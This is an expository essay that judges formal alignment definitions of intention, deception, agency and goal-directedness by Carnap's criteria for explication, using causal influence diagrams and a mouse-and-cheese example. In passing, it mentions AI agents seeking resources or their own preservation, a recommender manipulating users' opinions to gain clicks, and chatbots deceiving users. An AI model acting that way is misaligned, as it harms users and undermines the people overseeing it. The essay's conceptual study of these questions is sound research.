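# Formal definitions of deception, agency and goal-directedness judged by Carnap's criteria for explication

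## Explication and the causal models used in alignment definitions

Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) named the method in 1945 and set out its rules in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Scientists had long practised it without stating any rules. In a recent case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats as largely unproblematic, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 with three conditions. One is that the body has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto failed to meet all three conditions.

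Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have written mathematical definitions of intention, deception, agency and goal-directedness, many of them using causal models. Carnap's criteria can help us judge whether such a definition improves on the everyday psychological word it replaces.

### Carnap's method

Carnap called the vague concept the *explicandum* and its exact replacement the *explicatum*. He applied the terms to a dispute about probability. Some theorists used "probability" to mean the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, while others meant the frequency of an event in a long run of trials. Carnap thought these were two different explicanda, and that much of the dispute would end once each side said which one it was trying to make exact.

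The first step in an explication, before any definition, is to say which use of the word is at issue. In Carnap's examples, one person wants an explicatum for "salt" as cooks use the word, not for the wider class of compounds that chemists call salts, and another wants one for "true" as it applies to statements, not to friends or democracies. This clarification is informal, uses examples and counterexamples, and need only be clear enough for practical purposes. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the 1950 chapter, says a listener understands a speaker's term well enough when the listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers tend to skip this step and immediately start answering questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is justice?"

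Then comes the explicatum, which has to meet four requirements. Österblom reproduces Carnap's English wording in *Broadening Explication* (2025), a study of the method.

- **Similarity.** People must be able to use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum, but "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted".
- **Exactness.** Whoever proposes the explicatum must state the rules for its use exactly enough to bring it "into a well-connected system of scientific concepts".
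- **Fruitfulness.** The explicatum must be "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". For an empirical concept these are laws of nature, and for a logical concept they are theorems.
- **Simplicity.** The explicatum should be "as simple as the more important requirements (1), (2), and (3) permit".

Simplicity is thus a tie-breaker. Brun (2015) stresses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the other three criteria come in degrees. One explicandum may also have several adequate explicata. Philosophers still dispute what similarity and exactness require, and Carnap did not explain how to count "many" universal statements.

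His best-known example shows how far similarity can give way. In older usage a fish was, roughly, any animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled *piscis* to keep the two apart: cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have chosen differently. A concept just as exact could have kept the whales in, and it would have stayed much closer to what people meant by "fish". Zoologists preferred *piscis* because the animals it covers have far more in common with one another than the animals that merely live in water, and so it supports more general statements. They gave up similarity and got fruitfulness in return. (Carnap's definition has itself gone out of date, as Österblom notes: biologists now exclude whales chiefly because of their ancestry. One generation's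 explicatum can be the next generation's explicandum.)

Carnap held that zoologists changed a rule of language when they stopped calling whales fish, though factual discoveries gave them reason to change it. Calling a whale a fish was correct under the old meaning, so he rejected the claim that zoologists had discovered that whales are not fish.

The other main example is heat, which can be described with three kinds of concept. "Warm" is classificatory and sorts things into groups, "warmer than" is comparative and puts them in an order, and "temperature" is quantitative and assigns them numbers. Each step allows finer description and, more importantly for Carnap, more comprehensive laws. Here too the exact concept sometimes contradicts the vague one. If a person enters a moderately heated room first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside, the room feels warmer the second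 time, though the thermometer gives the same reading. People conclude that their sensation was misleading, not that temperature is a bad explicatum for warmth, so they already trust the new concept over the old one.

Carnap also considered defining temperature by sensation, so that two bodies have the same temperature whenever a person feels no difference between them. This definition would be closer to the explicandum, but it would complicate both the measuring procedure and every law that mentions temperature. It would also have an odd logical consequence, since one body could have the same temperature as a second, and the second the same temperature as a third, while the first and third plainly differed.

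Measuring a concept precisely is not enough to make it fruitful. Carnap observed that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, looked for laws connecting its values with anything else, found none, and dropped it. He thought that if physicists could measure the expansion of mercury precisely but had found no important laws containing the resulting number, they would have had good reason to drop temperature too and make do with "warmer".

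### Why an explication is not true or false

Carnap compared explication with ordinary problems in mathematics and science. "What is the product of 3 and 5?" is an exact question with an exact answer. The question of what happens when an electric current passes through water is also exact under good conditions. An explication starts from a vague concept, and is needed because the concept is vague. There is then no sharp fact about the old concept for the new one to match. Carnap wrote that asking whether the solution is right or wrong "makes no good sense because there is ...". One can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

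*Piscis* supports more generalisations than "animal that lives in water". This is a factual claim that zoologists could have found false, so the choice between the two concepts is not a matter of taste. The argument shifts from what fish really are to what each way of grouping animals lets zoologists state.

Carnap's work on confirmation shows the kind of gain he had in mind. Scientists often remark that some evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and two truisms about the word seem safe:

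1. Evidence confirms any hypothesis from which it follows.
2. If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.

Let E be any observation, such as that it is raining in Lund, and K any unrelated claim, such as that the Moon has a liquid core. E follows from the joint hypothesis "E and K", so by the first truism E confirms "E and K". K also follows from "E and K", so by the second truism E confirms K. Rain in Lund therefore confirms that the Moon has a liquid core, and by the same steps any observation confirms any unrelated claim. The philosopher Carl Hempel found a result of this kind in 1945.

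According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, Carnap dealt with the ambiguity of "confirms" by splitting the explicandum in two. Let P(H) be the probability of hypothesis H, and P(H | E) its probability given evidence E. Then E *absolutely* confirms H when P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, and E *incrementally* confirms H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence can meet one definition without meeting the other. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1% to 30% confirms it incrementally but leaves it probably false. If the threshold is 90%, evidence that lowers the probability from 99% to 95% still confirms the hypothesis absolutely, even though it counts against it.

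These definitions resolve the puzzle. The first truism holds for incremental confirmation (except when the hypothesis has probability zero or the evidence was already certain) but fails for absolute confirmation. The second holds for absolute confirmation, because a consequence of H is always at least as probable as H, but fails for incremental confirmation. Neither concept satisfies both truisms, so the argument fails at or before its second step. Nobody could have proved this about the word "confirms", because people used it in both senses without noticing.

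A definition can be flawless as mathematics and still fail to connect with the things people were talking about. Carnap illustrated this with arithmetic. Giuseppe Peano's axioms leave "0", "number" and "successor" as uninterpreted signs, and infinitely many structures satisfy the axioms. Someone who knows only the axioms can derive that 3 + 2 = 5, but cannot tell what "5" contributes to the sentence "the number of fingers on my right hand is 5". Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell supplied the missing interpretation by defining the number words in logical terms, and Carnap counted only their work as an explication. Formal definitions of psychological words could have the same problem as Peano's axioms.

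### Causal models, with a mouse

A small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is enough to introduce the notation that alignment researchers use for many of these definitions. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. A block of cheese lies to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

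A *variable* is anything in the situation that can take different values. There are three here: S, the side on which the cheese lies; D, the direction in which the mouse moves; and T, whether it gets the cheese. A *causal model* joins them with arrows from causes to their direct effects. An arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse reacts to the position of the cheese, and arrows run from both S and D to T. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable also has a rule that gives the probability of its values once the values of its direct causes are fixed. Multiplying the rules gives the probability of any complete course of events:

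P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

An ordinary statistical model could contain the same numbers, but a causal model also covers *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable from outside. Forcing the mouse to the left is written do(D = left). To calculate the effect, one removes the rule for D, replaces D with "left" in the other rules, and leaves everything else unchanged.

Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese. An onlooker who sees it go left can infer that the cheese is on the left, so the probability that the mouse gets the cheese, given that it went left, is 1. An experimenter who puts the mouse on the left learns nothing about where the cheese is, so the probability is one half. The mouse ends up in the same square both times, but the probabilities differ because the onlooker only observes the mouse's move, while the experimenter intervenes on it.

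An experimenter can also make a *soft* intervention, which changes a rule instead of a value, for instance by training the mouse to move away from cheese. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also point out that every such model assumes someone has specified how to measure and set each variable. Without that, a causal diagram is like Peano's axioms, a formal system whose terms have not yet been given an interpretation.

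### Decisions, utilities and policies

In the model so far, the mouse's movement follows a rule, and nothing marks it as a choice. To represent it as a choice, researchers turn the causal model into a *causal influence diagram*, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines as a loop-free graph with three kinds of variables. *Decision nodes* (drawn by convention as squares) represent choices, *utility nodes* (diamonds) represent what the agent is trying to obtain, and *chance nodes* (circles) represent everything else. No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which marks something the agent observes before choosing.

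For the mouse, D becomes a square while S and T stay circles. A new diamond, U, takes the value 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The arrow from S to D is now an information link.

Unlike an ordinary causal model, an influence diagram deliberately has no rule for its decision nodes. A *policy*, written π(d | s), supplies one by giving the probability of each action the agent might take for each thing it might observe. Once someone fixes a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model and all the calculations above apply to it. The policy's *expected utility* is the average of the summed utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability under that policy. If the mouse never acts at random, it has four policies to choose from. Going to the cheese has expected utility 1, going away from it has 0, and always going left or always going right has 1/2. A mouse that goes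 to the cheese with probability *p* has expected utility *p*. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

The diagram can express questions that are awkward to put in words. *Agent Incentives* gives an example closer to real AI systems, in which a recommender chooses whether to show a user political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the number of clicks, which is the recommender's utility. One can calculate how many clicks the recommender would get if it showed political posts to a user who held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Comparing this with the clicks it normally gets separates what it gains by changing the user's opinions from what it gains by other means, a distinction that the everyday word "manipulation" does not make precisely.

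The effect of intervening on a diagram that contains a decision can depend on whether the intervention comes before or after the agent settles on a policy. If an experimenter moves the cheese after the mouse has settled on a policy, and the mouse does not know, it behaves as before. If the experimenter announces the change, or repeats it until the mouse has learned, the mouse may change its policy. Kenton and colleagues call the first a *post-policy* intervention and the second a *pre-policy* intervention.

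When there are several agents, the diagram becomes a *causal game*, in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. The best policy for one agent may depend on the policies of the others, so researchers look for an equilibrium instead of a single optimal policy. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Deception has to be modeled as a causal game because it involves both a deceiver and a target.

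The mathematics of an influence diagram does not determine which variables should be drawn as decisions (squares) or utilities (diamonds). One could draw a stone's roll downhill as a decision and its reaching the bottom as a utility, and the calculations would still work. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two stances to describe what these labels add. A plain causal graph can represent the *physical stance*, which explains a system by its causes, and an influence diagram can represent the *intentional stance*, which explains it by what it is trying to achieve. Moving from the first to the second adds a hypothesis about the system, which the modeller should justify.

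### What the definitions are for

Kenton and colleagues say that researchers who use causal models to study the safety of machine learning systems tend to assume the diagram without much justification, and that a wrong diagram can lead to a wrong safety analysis. They are concerned about agents that pursue goals competently, which may behave badly in circumstances their designers did not foresee, and may seek resources or their own preservation because these help with almost any goal. An analyst who has misidentified the agent will look for these tendencies in the wrong part of the system.

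MacDermott and colleagues want a measure of agency for a related reason. Testers already look for agency in AI systems, proposals for governing AI depend on it, and some researchers recommend building systems with as little of it as possible. All of this work requires a way to tell how much agency a system has.

A language model that produces a false sentence may have lied or may have been wrong, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. In ordinary usage, whether a person's false statement counts as deception depends on what they believed and intended. A language model's beliefs and intentions are in doubt, so testers need a definition of deception in terms of something they can vary or observe.

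In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) scores six definitions of intelligence against all four of Carnap's requirements, including performance on IQ tests, maximising reward and the ability to predict. Chen finds none of them fully satisfactory and proposes a seventh, an extension of the predictive definition, which scores best. The verdict may be sound, but it also shows how much the requirements leave to judgement. Someone who is free to decide what counts as similar, exact and fruitful enough can usually justify the definition they prefer.

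Similarity is the easiest of the requirements to claim, because a definition written to fit an intuition will usually fit it. Exactness follows almost automatically from mathematical notation, provided that somebody has said what the symbols stand for. Fruitfulness is harder to fake. The concept of temperature let people state laws that they could not have stated with "warm", and distinguishing two notions of confirmation removed a paradox that the single word had produced. The practical question for each formal definition of intention, deception, agency or goal-directedness is therefore what someone can do with it that they could not do with the word.

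## What exactness and similarity require

Carnap wanted an explicatum exact enough to connect with other scientific concepts. Mathematical symbols are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The zoologists' definition of *piscis* contains no symbols, but "vertebrate" and "gills" already had settled uses in zoology, so anyone who knew them could sort a new specimen. An equation can be less exact than this definition. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that relates "intelligence" to "optimization power". The equation treats each as a single number, though each term covers various things that may not fit on one scale.

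According to *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011), Carnap relaxed the exactness requirement in 1963. The new concept only had to be more exact than the old one, and it could belong to a more exact part of ordinary language. On this view, a careful verbal definition of deception could be an explication, and a formula might fail to be one if nobody knows how to measure its variables.

### Exactness of form and exactness of application

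A definition is exact in *form* when its formula is unambiguous, so the same values always give the same answer. Mathematical notation can provide this kind of exactness, but it can't ensure that the definition is also exact in *application*, meaning that two people who separately apply it to the same real system would model that system in the same way.

Justus describes two definitions of ecological stability that differ in this respect. The first comes from the mathematics of dynamic systems. An ecosystem at equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a disturbance smaller than δ never moves the system further than ε from equilibrium. This definition is fully precise, but to apply it to a real meadow, an ecologist either needs an accurate mathematical model of the meadow, which is seldom available, or must observe the meadow indefinitely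 after one disturbance, without a second one occurring.

The ecologist David Tilman proposed the other definition in 1999. It requires only repeated measurements of each species' biomass, the total weight of its members. *Temporal stability* is the average biomass of the whole community divided by its standard deviation over time. Suppose two species each average 50 kilograms, with a variance of 100. If they vary independently, the variance of the total is 200, and the stability is 100/√200, or about 7. If one tends to do well when the other does badly, with a covariance of −50, the variance of the total falls to 100 and the stability rises to 10. Two ecologists with the same records will calculate the same number if they agree on which species and what period to include.

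Tilman's measure is easy to apply, but it ignores how a community responds to disturbance, which seems central to the idea of stability, and it has no general mathematical theory behind it. Lyapunov stability accounts for this response and has such a theory, but it is very hard to check in the field.

Causal influence diagrams are exact in form, but their application is exact only if two researchers studying the same chatbot would choose the same variables, draw the same arrows and mark the same nodes as decisions. Disagreement would matter because the results of applying some alignment definitions can change with the modeller's choice of variables. To test for disagreement, one could give several researchers the same system and definition, have them work separately, and compare their diagrams.

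Mathematicians face a similar gap when they use proof-checking software. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. But as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, and the program will then verify a proof of a different theorem. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes formalising five statistical arguments. The published conclusions were all true, but people still had to judge whether each formal statement matched the paper's claim. Translating an everyday word such as "deception" is likely to be harder, because the original is not already mathematics.

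### Mathiness

Readers can easily mistake a definition that is stated exactly for one that can be applied exactly. Lipton recalls that, early in graduate school, an experienced researcher advised him that a paper needed more equations. The researcher was describing how reviewers judge technical depth, not defending the practice.

Lipton and Steinhardt call the resulting fault *mathiness*, a term they take from the economist Paul Romer. It means mixing formal and informal claims without making clear how they relate. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and the theory can make weak arguments in the prose look stronger.

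Some of their examples are theorems that do not support a paper's main claim. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, included a theorem for convex problems, a well-behaved class that excludes neural network training. The proof later turned out to be wrong, although the method worked well in practice. Steinhardt also admits that one of his papers included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with its algorithm.

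Other statements cannot be classified by a reader as formal or informal. One paper said that, for a certain family of random functions in high dimensions, all local minima are "likely" to have an error "very close" to the lowest possible. This could be a theorem about what happens as the number of dimensions grows, or an observation about typical numerical values. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to loose appeals to real theorems. Researchers often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to justify using methods without guarantees, though the theorem does not rule out methods with guarantees.

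Another complaint in the same paper applies even more directly to alignment. Researchers sometimes give a technical quantity a suggestive everyday name, such as "curiosity" or "fear", and so bring in the word's associations without arguing that they apply. Algorithmic fairness researchers used terms from complex legal doctrines to name simple statistics. Lipton and Steinhardt think this misled policymakers about how easily engineers could build ethical requirements into a system. "Deception" and "intention" carry at least as many associations.

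Lipton and Steinhardt gave examples, including their own mistakes, but did not measure how common the fault was. Others have made similar charges since. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, quoted in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, judged a published physics paper based on work by OpenAI's GPT-5 to be wrong and warned of results that "look impressive because the formalism is sophisticated". Within AI safety, one critic has complained that the field's online forums reward impressive mathematics that does not yield a useful claim.

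*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of language models as graders of university-level proofs, compared the density of mathematical notation in each proof with the score the proof received. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, so both tended to score proofs with denser notation slightly higher. GPT-5.2 Pro, the newest of the three, showed no significant effect.

A paper on deception avoids mathiness if its theorems support what its prose says about deception. The theorems can do this only to the extent that the formal definition and the word "deception" apply to the same cases, which is why Carnap's requirement of similarity matters.

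### Testing a definition on examples

Authors commonly test similarity by collecting cases in which most people agree about whether the word applies, then checking whether the formula classifies them the same way. The formula can fail by covering cases to which the word doesn't apply, or by missing cases to which it does. Philosophers use the same method in *conceptual analysis*, where they propose a definition of a concept and look for counterexamples.

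The mouse and the cheese show how little a perfect score establishes. Suppose someone wants to define "pursues the cheese" and chooses three test cases: a mouse that always goes to the cheese, one that always goes away from it, and one that always goes left. Most people would say that only the first pursues the cheese. Here are two candidate definitions:

1. A mouse pursues the cheese if it gets it more often than a mouse that moves at random.
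2. A mouse pursues the cheese if no other policy would get it more often.

The three mice have expected utilities of 1, 0 and 1/2, so both definitions give the verdict we would expect for all three. However, a mouse that goes to the cheese three times out of four pursues it according to definition 1 but not definition 2.

Adding this fourth mouse to the test would rule out one definition, if people agreed about the case, but many others would still pass. Authors also choose their own examples and often adjust the formula until it handles them, so a perfect score partly reflects those adjustments. Even with unlimited examples, a perfect score would show only that the formula reproduces judgements people could already make. This is evidence of similarity, but it does not show that anyone can do more with the formula than with the word. The same is true when an author lists general properties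 the definition ought to have and then proves it has them.

Failing a test does not rule out a definition either. *Piscis* excludes whales, which the old meaning of "fish" included, and zoologists adopted it anyway. A failure matters more when it concerns the cases people wanted the definition for.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Carnap allowed too much departure from ordinary meaning. In a 1963 essay he argued that philosophical problems arise from the concepts people actually use, so only a close study of those concepts can solve them. He wrote that replacing them with exact scientific ones is "to change the subject", like giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. He also argued that scientific concepts could not replace ordinary ones in the kitchen, the law courts or the novel.

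Carnap replied that the new concept has to be more exact than the old one, but not necessarily scientific. People can keep the old concept and use the new one just where the old one causes trouble. If the new concept serves the same purpose there without creating the puzzle, it has solved the problem. Carnap also agreed that informal clarification could resolve some confusions by itself. Justus argues that this leaves room for much of what Strawson wanted, since describing the ordinary concept is the first step of an explication. Strawson and Carnap still disagree about the goal, because Strawson wanted to understand the concepts people have and Carnap wanted to improve them.

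In alignment, the strength of Strawson's objection depends on what the concept is used for. An engineer who wants to predict when a chatbot will leave users with false beliefs can use any concept that helps them do so, even one far from the everyday meaning of "deceive". A court deciding whether a company's chatbot deceived a customer needs a concept close to the legal one. The objection is strongest when a result obtained with the engineer's concept is presented to the court as "deception", much as the fairness statistics were presented to policymakers under legal names.

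### The conflict between similarity and fruitfulness

Philosophers sympathetic to Carnap have found a tension between two of his requirements, similarity and fruitfulness. A formal concept has to be similar enough to the everyday one to be about the same thing, but to be fruitful it has to reveal something the everyday concept did not, so it must also differ in some way.

This resembles an older puzzle called the *paradox of analysis*. An analysis of a concept seems unable to be both correct and informative, because a correct one means the same as the original concept. Carnap avoids the paradox by not requiring the same meaning, but he still has to give up some similarity to gain fruitfulness.

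The conflict arises in cases such as *piscis*, but not always. A definition can agree with the everyday word in all the clear cases and still be informative, because it settles unclear cases or has consequences nobody had worked out. Incremental confirmation, for instance, stays close to one ordinary use of "confirms" but resolves the puzzle about rain and the Moon.

The same philosophers argue that Carnap overemphasized exactness, which is valuable mainly as a means to fruitfulness. They support this with examples of simple prediction formulas. The Goldberg rule uses a patient's answers to a personality questionnaire to predict whether the patient is psychotic or neurotic. It is right about 70% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for clinicians. The economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula uses temperature and rainfall to predict the later prices of Bordeaux wines. It predicts them more accurately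 than the prices of the young wines do, which largely reflect the opinions of expert tasters.

Exactness helps in these cases because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to diagnose it in the next patient, and the formula has no such bias. But a badly chosen formula would be just as exact and consistent, and would predict poorly.

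More precision can make a concept less useful. Justus gives the example of belief, which qualitative probabilities may represent better than exact numbers. Carnap thought that some psychological concepts might have no adequate quantitative explicatum, in which case researchers should look for a good comparative or classificatory one. This is a reason to be cautious about assigning a system a precise degree of agency.

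### Computability and the convergence argument

Occasionally a definition has stronger evidence than a list of examples. In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining and applying functions. Others, including Kurt Gödel, used equations that define a function's values from values already calculated. These approaches look very different, but logicians proved that they cover exactly the same functions.

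Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) call this kind of support a *convergence argument* in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. If each definition merely reflected its author's preferences, their agreement on every function would be surprising. The agreement suggests that the informal idea already had a definite boundary, and it supports all the definitions at once. It is not proof, because their authors could have shared a mistake. The argument is also weaker when one definition borrows from another.

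The exact definition of computability was also fruitful, because it let Turing and Church prove that certain problems are unsolvable. One working method is enough to show that a problem is solvable, but proving that no method exists requires an exact account of what counts as a method.

*Feature attribution* methods try to explain a machine learning model's prediction by scoring how important each part of the input was to it. Bordt and colleagues note that different methods give very different scores, and conclude that they cannot all be formalising the same idea. They call this *divergence*.

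### Feasible computation

Many computable problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, so computer scientists also want an exact concept of *feasible* computation. They usually use a class of problems called P. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any fixed power, is about 10³⁰.

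Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, examine whether P is the correct explicatum and find several points in its favour. Ordinary models of computation, such as different kinds of Turing machine, give the same class P, even though some are faster than others. Running one polynomial-time algorithm after another still takes polynomial time. Problems with running times such as *n*¹⁰⁰ are technically in P but rarely arise in practice. Researchers also tend to improve slow polynomial-time algorithms. An early method for factoring polynomials took about *n*⁸ steps, and later work reduced this to about *n*³.

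But the word "feasible" has no single settled use. Researchers in property testing treat even reading the whole input as infeasible. Most people would call computing the *n*th Fibonacci number feasible, since it takes only repeated addition. Yet if *n* has 30 digits, the answer has more than 10²⁸ binary digits, too many for anyone to write down.

Ladha and colleagues also argue that no ordinary philosophical argument could show that P *must* be the right explicatum. Turing defended his definition of computability by analysing what a human clerk could do with pencil and paper. Suppose someone found an equally convincing argument that a clerk with limited time can solve exactly the problems in P. The same argument, applied to a clerk who can also flip a coin, would yield BPP, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve using random choices and a small chance of error. An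 argument precise enough to yield both results would also settle whether the coin lets the clerk solve more problems, and so whether P and BPP are the same class. That mathematical problem was still unsolved when Ladha and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

In October OpenAI released a proof that random choices add nothing for algorithms with very little memory (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*). This proof does not settle whether P equals BPP. Other questions about P also remain open, including whether it equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Even an answer to that question might not tell us what is feasible in practice. As Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, P could equal NP, but only through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing software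 still solves the problems people care about.

P has nevertheless been very fruitful. Cryptographers have used it to define a psychological concept, knowledge. By their definition, knowing something means having a solution to a problem when the solution is infeasible to find but feasible to check. Cryptographers can then prove that it is possible to convince others that one has such a solution without revealing it. Few philosophers would accept this as a general account of knowledge, and computer scientists who study networks of communicating machines use a different definition, but each definition is useful for its own purpose.

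### Which case the alignment concepts resemble

The alignment concepts look more like feasibility than computability. Definitions of agency, for example, start from different features of a system. Under one definition, a system is an agent if it would adapt to its actions having different consequences. Another measures how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. The two cannot be strictly equivalent, because the first gives a yes or no and the second gives a number.

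Partial agreement is possible, as the mouse shows. Definition 1 said that a mouse pursues the cheese if it does better than chance. A third definition could say that a mouse pursues the cheese if it is more likely to go left when the cheese is on the left than when the cheese is on the right. Call these two probabilities *a* and *b*. The mouse's expected utility is then

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

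This is greater than one half exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, so the two definitions always agree. This is a small case of convergence, because one definition is about success and the other is about responding to the environment.

The agreement depends on the cheese being equally likely to be on either side. If it is on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that always goes left gets it 90% of the time. This is much better than chance, though the mouse pays no attention to where the cheese is. Definition 1 counts this mouse as pursuing the cheese, but the third definition does not. The equivalence between Turing's machines and Church's notation has no such condition.

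Where definitions diverge, the everyday word may cover several concepts, as Carnap thought "probability" did. Each author then has to say which concept they are defining. A definition of agency can be worth having even though no author can claim it is the only correct one.

### Simplicity

Simplicity is only a tie-breaker. Justus notes that many concepts in successful scientific theories are complicated, and that Carnap did not count this against them. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a researcher could reasonably prefer the definition that compares *a* with *b*, because it does not require a utility function. But if the cheese is usually on the left, some mice count as pursuing it under one definition and not the other, so the researcher needs a better reason than simplicity to choose a definition.

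## What fruitfulness requires and how to check for it

Carnap asked for an explicatum that helps people formulate "many universal statements". Read literally, the requirement is far too easy to meet. Anyone who has defined "pursues the cheese" can produce any number of trivial statements, such as that every mouse that pursues the cheese is a mouse, or that every mouse that pursues the cheese either pursues it or is asleep. The philosopher Erik Olsson, whose criticism Österblom discusses, also noticed that Carnap did not ask for *true* statements. Carnap did add that he meant empirical laws or logical theorems, and these statements about mice are not laws. But people applying the requirement must still decide which laws and theorems count in a definition's favour, and that depends on the kind of concept.

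### Laws or theorems

Computability is a logical concept, and Turing's definition of it proved fruitful by leading to theorems, such as the result that some problems are unsolvable. Experiments could not strengthen or weaken those theorems. "Fish" is an empirical concept, so zoologists had to examine animals to find out whether *piscis* supported more generalisations.

"Deception" and "agency" are empirical too. People apply them to salesmen, cuckoos, companies and chatbots, and evidence can count for or against the claim that a chatbot deceives its users. The formal definitions, though, are about causal models, and a theorem about all causal models would hold even if there were no chatbots. A surveyor can learn a great deal about a field from a theorem of geometry, but only after someone has measured some of the field's sides and angles. Similarly, theorems count towards the fruitfulness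 of an alignment definition only if someone can show that real systems fit the model closely enough.

Carnap described a similar arrangement in physics in a 1966 book that Österblom quotes. He separated empirical laws, about things people can observe or measure fairly simply, from theoretical laws, about things such as electrons. He valued theoretical laws above all for predicting new empirical laws, which experimenters could then test. Intention is like an electron in that nobody can observe it directly in a chatbot's output. A general statement about intention therefore has to lead to statements about things testers can count, such as how often a chatbot gives a false answer under some condition.

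Carnap's wording is too strict for such concepts because few generalisations about minds or animals hold without exception. Justus mentions serious doubts about whether biology and psychology have laws at all. The philosopher Ruth Millikan observed that some concepts are valuable because they support many inferences, though hardly any of these are perfectly reliable. Justus would therefore also give a concept credit for making experiments easier, improving measurement, unifying theories or allowing more rigorous mathematics, provided that this helps people discover well-confirmed generalisations. By this standard, a finding that systems trained in a certain way *usually* mislead users who cannot check the answers would be a good result.

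"Deception" is also a term of blame, and Carnap's requirement that a fruitful concept help to state empirical laws or logical theorems excludes ethical and legal concepts. He thought ethical statements had no theoretical content. Olsson and others would widen the requirement to cover such concepts. Someone judging a formal definition can set this dispute aside as long as researchers offer the definition as a description of what a system does and treat whether its conduct is wrong as a separate question.

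### The objection that definitions prove nothing new

Suppose a researcher does use a new definition to prove a theorem. One can still object that the definition did none of the work. Logicians usually require two things of a definition:

- It must be *eliminable*: anyone can rewrite a sentence containing the new word as an equivalent sentence in the old vocabulary.
- It must be *conservative*: nobody can use it to prove a sentence in the old vocabulary that they could not have proved without it.

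According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, scholars have traced eliminability to Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century and to Porphyry in the third, and have found both requirements in Frege's *Begriffsschrift* of 1879.

An *explicit* definition, which makes the new word stand for a longer phrase, always meets both. If we replace the word with the longer phrase throughout a proof, the result is still a proof. A conclusion that did not contain the word is unchanged, so it can be proved without the word. For example, the earlier claim was that a mouse pursues the cheese exactly when it is more likely to go left when the cheese is on the left (probability *a*) than when it is on the right (probability *b*). If "pursues the cheese" means succeeding more than half the time, this becomes the claim that ½ + ½(*a* − *b*) is greater than ½ exactly when *a* is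 greater than *b*, which is true without any definition of pursuit.

Most formal definitions of intention, deception and agency are explicit definitions in the vocabulary of causal models, so researchers can prove the same results about causal models with or without them.

Dropping the requirements would not help. Suppose someone writes, "A system *aims* if it chooses actions for the sake of their effects, and every system trained by reward aims." It follows that every system trained by reward chooses actions for the sake of their effects. This conclusion does not contain the word "aims", so the supposed definition is not conservative. Its second half is a doubtful factual claim about training, in a place where readers don't expect to have to check facts.

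Justus writes that explication violates conservativeness, since Carnap wanted explicata to lead to new theorems. This is true of some explications, because Carnap allowed people to introduce a concept through axioms, which can have new consequences and can even, as Justus points out, make a formal system inconsistent. But explicit definitions never violate conservativeness, however fruitful they are.

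### How definitions help anyway

The usual reply is that definitions affect which regularities people notice, state and test. Frege followed both requirements and still thought that definitions in logic and mathematics should "extend our knowledge" by drawing boundaries that nobody had drawn before. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead wrote that a definition of a familiar idea, such as cardinal number, may "express a notable advance".

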